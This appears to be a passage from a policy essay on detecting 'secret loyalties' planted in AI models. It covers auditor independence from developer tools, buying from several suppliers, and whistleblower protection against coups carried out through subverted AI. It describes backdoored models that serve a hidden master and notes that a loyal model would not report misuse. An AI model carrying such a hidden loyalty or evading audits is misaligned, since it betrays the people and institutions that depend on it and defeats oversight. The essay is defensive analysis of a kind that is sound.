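An auditor that relies on the developer's tools is less independent than it seems. EconoTimes reports that METR's team works on Anthropic's equipment and can use Anthropic's internal tools. This probably makes the team faster, but anyone who controlled those tools could influence what the team sees. When the suspect is an insider, the auditor should bring its own trusted model, test scenarios and hashing software.

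Sending one company's training records to another company's model would create a new security problem. The auditor could instead run an openly available model on an isolated machine at the developer's offices. Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba, would be a poor choice for finding a loyalty to China but could be useful for finding one to the US government.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter, as does access. A repeatable test lets a second auditor confirm the first one's result. Auditors should still share some tests only with each other, to keep attackers from learning what the tests are.

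### Several suppliers

Buying from several companies limits the harm from a hidden loyalty that auditors miss. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from multiple providers, so that no single provider could enable a coup by subverting its systems. The providers must also rely on different AI projects, because if three contractors all used one company's model to design their systems, that model could compromise all three.

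Forethought warns against merging AI development into a single national project because that would leave no comparable outside model to audit the project's own. Having several suppliers costs more and gives thieves more places to attack. It also does little if the government is the suspect, because the government could put the same pressure on every supplier. Anthropic was one of the four companies with a Pentagon agreement in 2025, so excluding it leaves the Pentagon with fewer independent models to compare.

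### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee might know about a secret loyalty that no audit would find. Forethought calls for secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation, in case other forms of transparency fail. These measures cost little, and they are among the few that could work against a foreign agent, an executive or an official, since any of the three may need help from people inside the company.

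Current whistleblower protection is narrow. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 itself, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That may exclude an engineer who notices strange examples in the post-training data. Other whistleblower laws generally protect people who report something illegal, and Forethought points out that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal. Legislators could fix both problems by making it an offence to install an undisclosed loyalty and protecting any employee or contractor who reports one.

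Whistleblowers will become less useful as AI does more of the work, because an executive who can have AI systems install a secret loyalty needs fewer human accomplices. Forethought therefore suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, and training them to refuse to insert secret loyalties. A model already loyal to the executive would not alert anyone. Forethought would also keep different human teams in charge of different stages of development even after AI could run all of them, so more people could notice something wrong.
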